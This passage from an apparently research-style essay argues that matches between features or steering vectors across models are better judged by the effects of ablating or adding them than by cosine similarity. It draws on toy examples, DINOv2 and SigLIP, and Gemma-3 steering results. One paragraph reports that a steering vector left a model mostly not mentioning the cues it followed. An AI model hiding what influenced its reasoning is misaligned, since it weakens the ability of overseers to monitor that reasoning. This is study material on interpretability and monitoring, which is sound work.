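### Should effects replace cosines?

One reason to judge matches by their effects is that researchers who edit or steer a model care about those effects, and cosine similarity is at best a proxy for them. Li found that up to 41% of the pairs that pass the usual thresholds fail when compared by the effects of removing them. An effect on the output is also the same in any coordinates, so comparing effects avoids having to choose an inner product.

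Two directions with the same effect need not be the same direction. Adding (2, 0, 0) to toy model A's activation raises its sentiment score by 4, and so does adding (0, 0, 4), which is perpendicular to it. Adding (2, 50, 0) also raises the score by 4, because the second coordinate doesn't affect the score, yet its cosine with (2, 0, 0) is only 0.04. A successful transfer therefore shows that the transferred vector changes something that influences the behaviour, but not that the two models represent the concept in the same way, or even that the vector resembles one derived from the target model.

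Two different edits are more likely to appear to have the same effect when the test examines less of the output. In DINOv2, Li compares 257 final activations of 768 numbers each for every image, so two different edits are unlikely to agree by accident. That comparison isn't possible between models such as DINOv2 and SigLIP, because their final activations, like their intermediate ones, don't share coordinates. Studies of transfer mostly use a single score, such as a judge's rating or the preference between two answers, and many different changes to a model can produce the same score. Language models with the same tokenizer allow a stricter test, which compares the changes in the probabilities of all possible next tokens.

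Whether two effects look alike can also depend on which score is used. In Gemma-3 12B, steering raised the share of responses that mention the cue from 62% to 89% on MMLU and from 55% to 62% on GPQA. Nguyen and colleagues also measured how often the model didn't mention the cue when it chose the suggested answer. This fell from 31% to 5% on MMLU, but only from 39% to 37% on GPQA. The GPQA vector seems to have made the model mention cues mostly when it hadn't followed them, which would do little to help someone monitoring its reasoning.

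Tests of effects need baselines, just as cosine similarities do. Random directions are a weak baseline, as the experiments with sycophancy vectors showed. A map fitted to shuffled pairs, or a transferred vector for a different concept, is harder to beat. The vectors also need to disturb the model equally, or the comparison may mostly reflect their strength. A test covers only the inputs it uses, so two features that have the same effect when a model processes photographs of animals may have different effects on street scenes.

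Some features have hardly any effect to compare. Li tests a feature only if removing it measurably changes the output, because the error is divided by the size of that change. All the sampled features met this condition. But removing a feature that reliably detects discussion of weapons might have little effect, because other features carry the same information. An auditor who uses that feature to monitor a model needs its match to be active on the same texts, and comparing coefficients tests this better than ablation would.
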